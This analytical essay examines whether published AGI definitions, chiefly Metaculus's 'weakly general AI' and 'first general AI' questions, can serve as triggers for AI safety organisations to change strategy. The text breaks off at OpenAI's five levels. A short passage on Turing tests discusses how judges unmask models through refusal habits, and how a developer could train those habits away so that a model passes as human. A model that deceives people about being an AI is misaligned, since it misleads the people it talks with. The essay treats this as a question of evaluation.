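# Published definitions of AGI as triggers for changing AI safety strategy

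## What a trigger for changing AI safety strategy must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human-level or better ability across a wide range of tasks. The exact meaning varies between users, and several groups have published definitions meant to let people say when AGI has arrived. The best known come from the forecasting website Metaculus, the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop over a few years. An organisation that works on AI safety (preventing serious harm from advanced AI) might want to use one of these definitions as a trigger, an observable event that it has decided in advance will make it change its plans.

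### Why fix a trigger in advance

Suppose a foundation funds doctoral students and long-term research into how AI systems acquire their goals. This is a sensible use of the money if dangerous systems are fifteen years away. If they are three years away, many of the students will graduate too late, and the foundation would do better to fund work that produces results within a year or two, such as better monitoring of the models that companies already run. For the same reason, a technical research group might move half its staff into policy because it thinks the rules binding AI companies now matter more than another research result. Both changes are hard to undo, because a cancelled scholarship programme loses its applicants and researchers who leave a field for two years fall behind.

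If the organisation waits to decide when the time comes, people may by then have got used to developments that they would once have seen as reasons to change strategy. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for pausing AI development that somebody might have written down in 2020, such as an AI that appears to behave deceptively, and argues that AI models have since met or come close to meeting all of them. The list was made with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of what anyone in 2020 would have signed. Still, a written condition is harder to reinterpret later than one that people only remember.

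Holden Karnofsky gives two further reasons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). First, people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect it soon get real precautions, while those who expect it later give up little beyond the resources spent on testing. Second, a commitment gives people something to prepare for. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to greatly speed up hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. Karnofsky has a stake in the idea, since he helped develop it in 2023 and, according to his Harvard page, now works on Anthropic's own policy of this kind.

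But he acknowledges that today's conditions may look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning, and that the risks that matter most may be ones nobody has listed. These drawbacks are a reason for a safety organisation to have a trigger start a prepared review, with a default answer already written, rather than automatically redirect its whole budget.

### Signposts, tipping points and tripwires

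Military planners worked out much of this long before anyone applied it to AI. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, because extrapolated trends were a poor guide to the distant future and, after the Soviet collapse, to the near future as well. Planners list the assumptions on which a plan rests, identify those that could fail within the planning period, and choose signposts for them. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. Planners also take shaping actions to influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book of the same title illustrates the method with a dinner on a restaurant patio. A morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost, and a diner who sees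 it should postpone or ask for a table indoors. A safety organisation might assume that dangerous AI is at least ten years off, and a published AGI milestone would then be a candidate signpost.

In water management, *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) added a timetable for changing measures and tested the approach on a plan for the Rhine delta. Each measure works only up to an adaptation tipping point, where it stops meeting the plan's objectives. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which planners start the next measure. They don't need the exact date of the tipping point, because an estimate such as "within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest, 60 at the latest" is enough for planning.

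Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, work backwards from that point. They subtract the time needed to study, prepare and carry out the next measure to find the last moment for a decision, and the signal should come before then. They say a signpost should be measurable and timely, rarely give a false alarm or miss a real signal, and convince the people who have to act. They also say the signal has to fit how the responsible institutions actually make decisions, a requirement that planners of AI strategy could easily overlook.

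The closest equivalent in AI is Karnofsky's if-then commitment. Under it, a developer whose model has capability X (the tripwire) must have protections Y in place, or else delay deployment or development. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six tripwires, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research. He wants a plausible account of how the capability would cause harm, with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might appear fairly soon, and the protections should be hard enough to put in place that they need preparation.

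Karnofsky also wants the wording to be precise enough to guide a test, and he thinks the company policies of the time were too vague. OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training, which leaves a great deal to whoever designs the test. He proposes a limit eval, the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a harmless laboratory task of equal difficulty. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably act as if it had the ability.

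People who write tripwires start from a harm and work back to the capability that would cause it. Most definitions of AGI start instead from a comparison with human ability, so connecting them to harm requires a separate argument.

### Three tests

A trigger must first be unambiguous, so that informed people would agree that the event has happened, even if they wish it had not. Dewar and his co-authors thought this was the harder part of making a signpost clear. In one of their imagined futures, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not establish this, and they concede that interventions in three of the next four conflicts, or even in all of the next seven, would not either. They found technological signposts easier, because planners can watch for the demonstration of a new weapon and know roughly how long armies take to field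 one. A signpost should also be difficult to fake, which matters when a company profits from announcing a milestone or from denying it.

The second test is that the trigger come early enough. Call the danger date the moment after which acting no longer helps. It may fall well before any visible harm, at what some writers call a point of no return. The condition is then:

milestone date + delay in recognising it ≤ danger date − time the response takes

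Put differently, the lead time, which runs from the recognition of the trigger to the danger date, must be at least as long as the response. (In the climate literature "lead time" often means the time the response itself needs, which is a separate quantity.)

Suppose an organisation needs 18 months to wind down old projects, hire people and get useful results from them, and experts argue for 6 months before they accept that the milestone has been reached. The milestone must then come at least 24 months before the danger. If the danger arrives in January 2030, the organisation has to start by July 2028, and the milestone has to be reached by January 2028. If the argument lasts a year instead, the organisation has only 12 months left to respond and will still need another six when the danger arrives. Ambiguity about the milestone therefore reduces the time left to respond, even when everybody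 eventually agrees.

Nobody knows the danger date, so an organisation can only estimate the share of futures it considers plausible in which the condition would hold. It can raise that share by drawing up plans and contracts beforehand, which shortens the response. It can also act on signs that the milestone is near instead of waiting for the milestone itself, which the Carnegie Endowment primer calls leaving a "buffer".

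If neither is enough, planners can still use RAND's method, which asks whether there will be a warning and whether it will leave time to act. They can wait if it will. If no warning will come, they can wait only if the action is quick enough to help after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, they should consider acting in the near term. A milestone that leaves too little time to act therefore doesn't justify inaction. If every available milestone comes too late, an organisation has to decide on its present evidence.

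The third test is that the trigger be tied to risk: danger soon must be more likely if the event happens than if it does not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an organisation puts the chance of danger within three years at 20%. It expects a certain trigger to have fired by now in 80% of the worlds where danger is that close, and in 30% of the others. In a hundred such worlds the counts are these:

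| | Danger within three years | No danger within three years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger has fired | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Trigger has not fired | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The trigger fires in 40 worlds, 16 of which are dangerous, so the probability of danger rises from 20% to 40% when it fires. If it does not fire, the probability falls to 4 in 60, or about 7%. The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which is 30% here. With a rate of 5%, the same trigger would raise the probability to 80%. With a rate of 80%, it would leave the probability at 20%.

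Whether 40% justifies a change of plan depends on the stakes. If changing course gains B when the situation is dangerous and loses C when it is not, it is worthwhile at 40% if B is more than one and a half times C. At the original 20%, B had to be more than four times C. A trigger like this one should therefore change the plans only of organisations whose ratio of B to C lies between those figures. Those with a higher ratio should have changed course already, and those with a lower one should keep their current plan. The weak point is that the 80% and the 30% are judgements, because there are no past arrivals of AGI from which to count false alarms.

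The second and third tests also conflict. An earlier milestone leaves more time, but it is usually passed in more of the harmless worlds too. Haasnoot and colleagues treat early, uncertain signs as weak signals, which people can use to begin studying the new situation, and later signs as strong signals that a tipping point is likely. The Dutch water programme did roughly this when signs of faster sea-level rise appeared, commissioning more research without changing the plan's schedule. A safety organisation could similarly use one milestone to start drafting a new plan and a later one to put it into effect.

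### Why "AGI" needs a definition that people can check

In ordinary use, "AGI" fails the first test because people mean different things by it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an illusion of consensus, in which the term's familiarity hides this disagreement. Some people have in mind the variety of tasks a system can do, others its ability to learn new ones, and others its economic value. One system can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so two well-informed people can agree on all the facts about it and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A trigger therefore needs an operational definition, stated as conditions that people can check, such as test scores or demonstrations. Such a definition does not settle what AGI really is, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the disagreement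 partly reflects different values, which no test will reconcile. An organisation looking for a trigger does not have to resolve this, since it only needs people to agree on whether the stated conditions hold. It does have to deal with another problem the paper raises, which is that developers chase the score on any benchmark that stands in for AGI. A high score may then be a poor guide to what a system can do elsewhere, and therefore to how dangerous it is.

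Forecasting platforms have had to write definitions of this kind because they could not score forecasters without them. On Metaculus, which started in 2015, anyone can sign up and forecast events, giving a probability for a yes-or-no question or a range of dates for a "when" question. Each question has resolution criteria, written rules for settling it that are meant to let everyone understand beforehand which outcomes count. The site combines the answers into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus is not a prediction market, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Forecasters receive scores designed to reward them for stating what they really believe.

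A forecasting question about AGI can give a safety organisation a ready-made milestone, with a body that will rule on whether it has occurred, and a running estimate of when it will occur. The estimate might itself serve as an early signal, much as the Dutch programme monitors projected sea levels as well as measured ones. The milestone and the estimate are only as useful as the question's resolution criteria. Forecasters predict when those criteria will be met, and if the criteria have little to do with danger, an accurate forecast will not help anyone decide when to change strategy.

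## Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI"

Forecasters on Metaculus can predict two different dates for the arrival of AGI. The easier milestone comes from a question that opened on 18 January 2020, and about 1,700 people had forecast it by October 2025. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions:

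1. It can reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would earn the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, or on a comparable dataset where people also reach 90%.
3. Working only from images of the pages, it reaches the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 this meant a score of 600.
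4. It can learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and standard controls alone, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on such tests. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can only interpret if they know something about the world. In "the vase did not fit in the box because it was too big", "it" means the vase, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the box. The SAT is an exam that US colleges use in admissions. Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game in which the player collects keys and dodges enemies. AI researchers adopted it as a test because points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback.

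One "unified" system has to do all of this. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, one for each task.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers confidently and credibly state that it meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the vote comes much later. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict a date that no safety organisation could have acted on at the time.

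### Changes to the wording

The Metaculus question containing these four conditions originally had a bolder title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. According to its text, AGI is hard to define precisely, and this version set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on the site, about machines matching people in an adversarial test. Many readers saw only the title. Forum users complained that the conditions fell well short of what most people mean by AGI, and that nobody knew how many forecasters had read them.

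Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, made a similar concession in a footnote on 12 April 2022, but still wrote of "the first AGI" and thought that meeting the bar would have immense implications. A week later, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) used the name "weakly general AI", so Metaculus had changed the question's title by then. The complaints probably prompted the change, though Metaculus's reasoning is unclear.

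A later change made the SAT condition easier to meet. At first, the system's training data had to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although developers could use any other mathematics problems that were arguably distinct. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the question as it stood in March 2023, with the new name and the old limit. By February 2026 the limit had been removed, again for unclear reasons. It had probably become impossible to enforce, since companies rarely publish lists of their training data, and data taken from much of the public internet will include many SAT papers. Without the limit, outsiders can check the condition more easily, but a high score may partly reflect memorization.

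Neither change is scandalous, but if an organisation had adopted this question as a trigger in 2020, someone else would since have changed the trigger's terms. An organisation that borrows a definition should therefore keep its own dated copy.

### Which conditions have models met?

Most of the argument is about the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two randomised, pre-registered experiments on separate groups of participants. Each participant talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged which was the person. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instruction, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%, which was not significantly different from the result for the people it was compared with. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI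 model used as a baseline, reached 21%, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%.

The Loebner finals were harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, reconstructs the format up to 2018. In each of four 25-minute rounds, four judges each questioned a bot and a person, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers held one more contest in 2019, in a different format without such judges, and then discontinued the prize. No system can now win the medal that the condition refers to, so somebody has to decide whether a given system would have won it.

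The post also points out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If judges cannot tell bot from human, each picks the bot half the time, so the bot has an 11 in 16 chance (about 69%) of fooling at least two of four judges. "Reliably" therefore can't mean winning nearly every contest. If GPT-4.5 kept its 73% rate under Loebner rules, and the judges' verdicts were independent, it would fool at least two of the four about 94% of the time. The key uncertainty is whether it could keep that 73% rate through 25 minutes with an expert trying to expose it.

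There are reasons to doubt it. A judge who finds one weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it. A participant in another forum discussion, *Is weakly general AI already possible*, suggested playing a board game by text, because GPT-4 was bad at most board games. But *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reported that an unpractised judge could typically identify a bot within two minutes, and the 2025 experiments show how quickly that stopped being true.

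Metaculus's administrators take the stricter view that the condition calls for an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They infer this from transcripts of past contests, in which judges asked Winograd-type questions. Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats with ordinary participants do not meet that standard, so their result does not establish that GPT-4.5 would pass such a test, though it might.

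Related Metaculus questions have had the same problem. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed with a community forecast of 60% and was still awaiting resolution in December 2024. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was resolved as ambiguous. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a tougher test, and in October 2025 forecasters still expected the first pass in May 2029, even though Jones and Bergen had published their Turing test study seven months earlier.

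People dispute the Winograd and SAT conditions much less, and one participant in the GPT-4-era debate called everything except the Turing test relatively easy. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed in February 2026 that GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd one and GPT-4 the SAT one, leaving only the Atari game. The GPT-3 example is doubtful, because OpenAI's own results for that model on Winograd-type tests were below 90%. Mollick also credits three different models, while the question requires one system to meet all four conditions. This is probably a small obstacle, because newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, but someone would still have to show that a single system meets them all.

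The exploration part of the Montezuma's Revenge condition seems clearer than the other conditions, since anyone can count rooms. Specialised programs reached that standard years ago. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans*, the best version of one OpenAI program found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level and occasionally all of them. The condition also requires the model to be general and to explore the rooms with little practice.

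In September 2026, some people declared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to be AGI. That month, Joey Krug published a video of the model playing the game, pausing to reason as it went. He doubted that this met the question's detailed criteria.

A run on a different game, the 3D puzzle game Portal, shows how much time such pauses can add. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze connected Astra to the game. The software froze the game while the model thought, then ran the inputs it had chosen. Astra finished the game with 3,336 tool calls. The recordings last about 24 hours, or about two with the pauses cut out. CozyBlaze said that people should not treat the run as a benchmark.

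It is unclear whether playing Montezuma's Revenge in this way would meet the condition. A run of similar length would fall within the 100-hour limit, whether or not the thinking time counted. But "real-time play" could mean either that the hours are measured by the game's clock or that the system has to keep up with the game. CozyBlaze's software also gave Astra the position of the player's character, and a system given that information is not working from visual input alone. It is also unclear what "learn" requires of a model that may have read walkthroughs of the game during training.

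Some people would settle such doubts by considering what the condition was meant to test. One tester of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, argued that it already met the original intention because it had corrected its mistakes and tried new strategies in a simple platform game made for the test. The tester admitted that the visual and physical demands of the real Atari game seemed far beyond it. Someone who wants to know how well a system explores an unfamiliar environment might accept this argument, but a panel that follows the written text could not.

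None of this evidence has resolved the question, and no ruling on Krug's video is known. The median date was about 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and October 2027 in October 2025. Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026) still showed the question as open, with a median of August 2028.

### Do the four tasks imply danger?

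None of the four conditions involves weapons, hacking or AI research, so a system could indisputably meet them all without demonstrating ability in any of these areas. The Turing test comes closest to testing a dangerous ability, since the system has to deceive a judge, but much of that deception consists of hiding what it can do. A system can fail the test by showing too much knowledge. Steve Worswick, who built the bot that won bronze in 2018, gave the example of a judge asking for the population of Norway, where an exact answer would sound less human than "no idea".

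Defenders of the question reply that the tasks are only a sample. A single system that can handle a conversation, a maths exam and an unfamiliar video game can presumably do much other human work, including AI research. It could then help build better systems, which would build better ones in turn, and the danger would come from the systems at the end of that process.

This argument is weak because the criteria allow special training for the four tasks. A company could fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the game. The result would be one network, with no separate component for each task, and it could explain its answers, so it would satisfy the unified rule. It might be worse at everything else, because fine-tuning a model on one task often weakens it at others. Defenders say nobody appears to have done this.

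They have a point, because the models that have come closest are general-purpose products. For GPT-4.5 or Astra, it is sound to infer broad ability from the four tasks, though people can also observe that ability directly, without relying on an Atari game. Broad ability is much weaker evidence that a model can automate AI research. By Mollick's generous count, GPT-4.5 met the hardest of the language conditions in early 2025, but it could not have run a research programme unsupervised.

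It is also strange for the outcome to depend on reaction speed. If Astra can explore all 24 rooms only with pauses, the question stays open. Yet a system that helps somebody make a weapon, or designs the next generation of AI models, can pause as often as it needs to.

### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Metaculus also has an estimate of how much time might follow the milestone. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks how long the first superintelligent AI, a system far above human ability, will take to arrive after weak AGI. The median for casens's question was about 42 months in November 2024. Metaculus showed about 30 months in July 2025, and by the end of October the figure had risen slightly:

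| Date | Median, in months | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 141.6 | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2 to 120 | 320 |
| 30 October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5 to 135 | 332 |

In October, forecasters gave a 25% chance that superintelligence would follow within nine and a half months and a 25% chance that it would take more than eleven years. In July, they had given about a 12% chance of a gap of more than fifty years and about a 1% chance of a gap of less than a day. A related question about a superintelligent "oracle", which would answer questions rather than act in the world, had a median forecast of 22.4 months in late October.

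The organisation from the earlier example needs 24 months, including six to argue about whether the milestone has arrived. That falls between the lower quartile and the median of the October forecast, so by that forecast it has a 50% to 75% chance of having enough time. If the argument lasts a year, the organisation needs 30 months, and its chance is only slightly better than 50%.

These figures may overstate the time left to act, because they count the months to superintelligence itself and the point of no return may come sooner. Nobody can compare the forecasts with the outcome until a superintelligent system exists. A safety organisation can use the forecasts to see how widely opinions differ, but should not plan around 33 months as though it were a measured quantity.

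### Verdict on the three tests

The question is too ambiguous to pass the first test. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize* treated the Turing test as the hardest condition, but in 2026 Mollick considered it met and thought only the Atari game remained. People who disagree about which conditions remain will not agree on when the last one is met. A vote by the author and his two experts would settle the question for Metaculus, but an organisation would have to wait for that vote. Developers can also settle the question with a credible statement, which gives a say to companies that may profit from the announcement.

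It is uncertain whether the milestone would come early enough, and the companion estimate probably makes its timing look better than it is. Building a dangerous system doesn't require playing Montezuma's Revenge, so the last condition may remain unresolved only because no one has properly demonstrated it. One commenter on the Loebner post thought AI might automate its own software research before passing a test of that standard. In that case, the trigger would fire after the period when an organisation most needed to act.

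The question is weakest in its link to risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the organisation in the earlier example puts the chance of danger within three years at 20%. It expects the question to have resolved positively in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 70% of the others, because the result depends heavily on who runs a demonstration and how strictly the panel reads the text. A positive resolution would then raise its estimate from 20% to about 22%, which hardly justifies moving staff or cancelling grants. In 2020 a system that met all four conditions would have been a great surprise and should have prompted a review. An organisation that still has no review under way when the question resolves could use the event as a reminder, but it should not assume that it can wait while the question is open.

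## Metaculus's question on the first general AI system

Metaculus's harder milestone comes from a question that Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who writes about AI, opened in August 2020. Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions:

1. It can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files.
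2. Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, on its own.
3. It scores at least 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. An older version of the text also required at least 75% in every subject.
4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, at the first attempt.

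In an adversarial test, the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to do their best to unmask the machine. The Ferrari is a detailed hobby kit of a 1979 Formula One car. As with the question on weakly general AI, one unified system has to do everything. About 1,800 people have made forecasts, and their median date in March 2026 was September 2032, according to a copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

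### Two written tests

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine, with four possible answers to each question. OpenAI reported an average of about 92% for its o1 model in September 2024, so models have met the condition as it now stands. The 75% floor was harder to meet because many of the virology questions have wrong or unclear answers in the official key, and these alone could make a system that knew the subject well fall short. Metaculus had dropped the floor by February 2026, though its reason is unclear. A separate Metaculus question about the same test, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open in November 2025, more than a year after o1's result.

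The APPS condition is stricter than its 90% threshold suggests, because a program must pass every test for its problem and the system gets only one attempt. With five independent attempts, a model that solves a problem 60% of the time would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. A Longterm Wiki summary from when GPT-4o and o3 were among the leading models puts them well short of the question's coding and robotics conditions. Today's models are much better at programming and could probably meet the APPS condition, but AI companies have moved on to harder programming tests and rarely publish APPS scores, and no qualifying result is known.

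### The Ferrari and the unrun Turing test

No robot is known to have built the model Ferrari or anything that Metaculus has accepted as its equivalent. The developer can supply the AI's robotic arms and hands, and one successful build is enough. But the AI has to follow instructions written for hobbyists and handle small parts without a person stepping in.

No one appears to have run the two-hour Turing test either. GPT-4.5 succeeded in five-minute text chats with ordinary participants. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a preregistered experiment, ran the test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and culture to give the model more trouble. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which is close to chance. But the sample is so small that judges who could spot the machine 60% of the time would do this badly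 in about one such experiment in five.

Other results suggest that a determined judge could still find signs that distinguish a machine from a person. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of dialogues and had to identify the one between two people. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Speech may be another weakness for AI systems. Human evaluators in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time, ten percentage points better than the best AI judge. That experiment may exaggerate the difficulty of the Metaculus condition, which requires only audio files in a messaging conversation, so a system could refine a recording before sending it.

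Judges can also try to identify the model by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Most people would not supply the instructions either, but few would refuse with the polite lecture typical of a commercial chatbot. A developer could train a version without this and the other habits that give a model away, but it has little commercial reason to do so. The condition might therefore remain unmet because nobody has built a model to meet it.

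### What "and" does to the date

Because all four conditions must hold, the question cannot resolve before the slowest of them. Suppose developers of general-purpose systems meet them on these invented dates:

| Condition | Invented date |
|---|---|
| MMLU | March 2026 |
| APPS | October 2026 |
| Turing test | March 2029 |
| Ferrari model | September 2032 |

The question resolves in September 2032 at the earliest. Suppose also that AI automates most office and research work in January 2030, and that changing strategy no longer helps after that. The trigger then fires at least 32 months too late because of the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari. If engineers had solved that task in 2027, the question would have resolved in March 2029, when a system passed the Turing test. That is ten months before January 2030, but the organisation in the earlier examples needs 24 months, so it would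 still have run out of time.

Requiring all four conditions also makes the forecast date later. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance that all four are met by then is at most 80%, and about 41% if the conditions are independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They are not fully independent, since better general models help with all of them, but robotics also depends on hardware and on data about physical movement. The median date for this question can therefore be late even if forecasters expect automated research early. Someone who reads the median as a forecast of "AGI" may conclude that there is more time than the forecasters expect.

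Requiring all the conditions together reduces false alarms. A developer could train a narrow system to do well on MMLU, but such a system is unlikely to also assemble the model Ferrari and withstand two hours of hostile questioning. However, an organisation that waits for Metaculus to resolve the question gets no warning as individual conditions are met. It can avoid this by recording when each one is met.

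### Who decides, and on what evidence

Whether a system has reached the required scores on the written tests is hard to dispute. For the Turing test, a single demonstration is enough, and a "sufficiently similar" test also counts, provided that Metaculus's administrators consider it well designed. The criteria do not specify how many judges there must be or what share of them the machine must fool. They also require the machine to pass "reliably", which is hard to reconcile with accepting a single demonstration. The assembled Ferrari must be satisfactory, and a sufficiently similar demonstration is again enough. The administrators therefore have the most discretion over the conditions that are likely to be met last.

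The betting site Manifold mirrors the question as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, using the older text, which includes the 75% floor and the full resolution rules. According to that text, the rules are much the same as for the question on weakly general AI, and a confident, credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve the question.

A company could then settle the question without building a Ferrari or inviting a judge, if people found its statement credible, which would weaken the effect of the "and". It is unclear whether Metaculus still accepts such statements, but it has certainly changed other parts of the text. It dropped the floor, and it must have added the programming condition after forecasting began, because APPS was published in 2021.

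Barnett later judged his own operationalisation to be out of date. He pointed readers to a new question, which he considered a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI, on when an AI will first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. Metaculus opened it in July 2022. It drops the car and the written tests and defines its terms much more closely:

- A long test lasts at least two consecutive hours.
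- In an informed test, every judge and every human participant has an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
- In an adversarial test, the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, and the human participants try to show that they are human.
- The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

The pass rule is lenient because the AI only has to seem more human than one of the five human participants (20%). If each judge names the likeliest machine, the AI passes as long as no more than half of them name it. Judges guessing at random among the six candidates would pick the AI one time in six, so it could pass even if they identified it three times as often as chance. The test is difficult because everyone involved is an expert and has been told to make the AI lose.

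Metaculus's administrators also judge whether this test was well designed, and they try to exclude cheating and conflicts of interest. But they apply a stated pass mark, which makes the outcome easier to agree on. The replacement question also drops the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari, which removes the delay from robotics. The older question is still open and had far more forecasters in October 2025, about 1,800 compared with 175 for the replacement.

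### Short tasks and imperfect imitations

Critics disagree about whether the four conditions are too easy or too hard to meet. Those who think they are too easy point out that the tasks are short. An MMLU question takes a person a minute or two, a programming problem perhaps an hour, and the conversation two hours. A lawyer or a scientist has to work on one project for weeks, notice when it has gone wrong and decide what to do next. A system could pass every test and still be unable to do this. Longterm Wiki's summary similarly cautions that such a system may not be "sufficiently agentic" to replace human workers.

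The creator of a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, will decide whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question deserves to be called AGI. As a rough guide, the creator will consider whether fundamental limitations prevent the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the question would prove too weak, but this reflects the opinions of only seven traders.

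The criticism was stronger when models could work unsupervised for only a few minutes. Astra's run through Portal lasted about 24 hours, much longer than the Turing test. By the time a system can build the model Ferrari, it will probably be able to handle long office tasks too, although the criteria still do not require this.

Sempere (2023), in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, makes the opposite complaint. The title refers to the test used to identify androids in *Blade Runner*. He wrote the essay after forecasting on a definition of AGI that required an AI to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. He thought such a system might take a very long time to arrive, because he expects AI systems to keep some identifying quirks, such as bland speech, favourite phrases or ignorance of recent news, long after they have transformed the economy. He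 had found the image generator DALL-E 2 useful for altering the jacket in a picture of himself, even though it was bad at drawing teeth.

Some of Sempere's examples are out of date, since image generators now draw hands and teeth well. His argument has held up better. If a language model can pick out the human dialogue in 78% of pairs, then machines can still be told apart from humans, yet people already use AI for a great deal of paid work. The argument applies to danger at least as well as to economics, because an AI could break into computer networks or design a pathogen without passing as human.

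Passing the test would not show that a system is dangerous either. It could imitate a person for two hours and still have no goals of its own, or lack the means to overpower anyone. It would have deceived alert opponents, but only because the experimenters had asked it to, so the result would be evidence that it can deceive people, not that it is inclined to.

### Verdict on the three tests

People would find it somewhat easier to agree on whether this question's conditions had been met than on whether those of the weaker companion question had. Two of its conditions are numerical, and none depends on a discontinued prize. People could still argue for months about whether a Turing test was well designed or whether another assembly task was equivalent to assembling the model Ferrari. Barnett's replacement would be easier to settle, which makes it a better trigger for an organisation that wants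 to use a Turing test.

The question's main weakness as a trigger is that it may resolve too late. An AI system could automate research without dexterous robotic control or the ability to pass as human, and either requirement could delay resolution for years. An organisation should assume that in many of the futures it worries about, the question will still be open when the danger arrives.

A positive resolution of this question would be strong evidence of danger, but the question staying open is hardly any evidence of safety. Suppose an organisation puts the chance of danger within three years at 20%. It thinks there is a 15% chance that the question would have resolved by now if danger is that close, and a 3% chance if it isn't. These figures are invented, but they reflect a milestone that is hard to reach and often late. A positive resolution would raise the organisation's estimate from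 20% to about 56%, easily enough to start an urgent review. While the question stays open, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

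## OpenAI's five levels

Each Metaculus question gives an organisation one date, with no official warning as it approaches. A scale with several steps could be more useful, because an organisation might start a review at one step and change its plans at the next. OpenAI's leaders showed staff such a scale at a meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) made it public two days later.

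The levels became public in two versions. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the short descriptions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI*, a syndicated copy of Bloomberg's story, has fuller ones:

| Level | Name | Short description | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|---|
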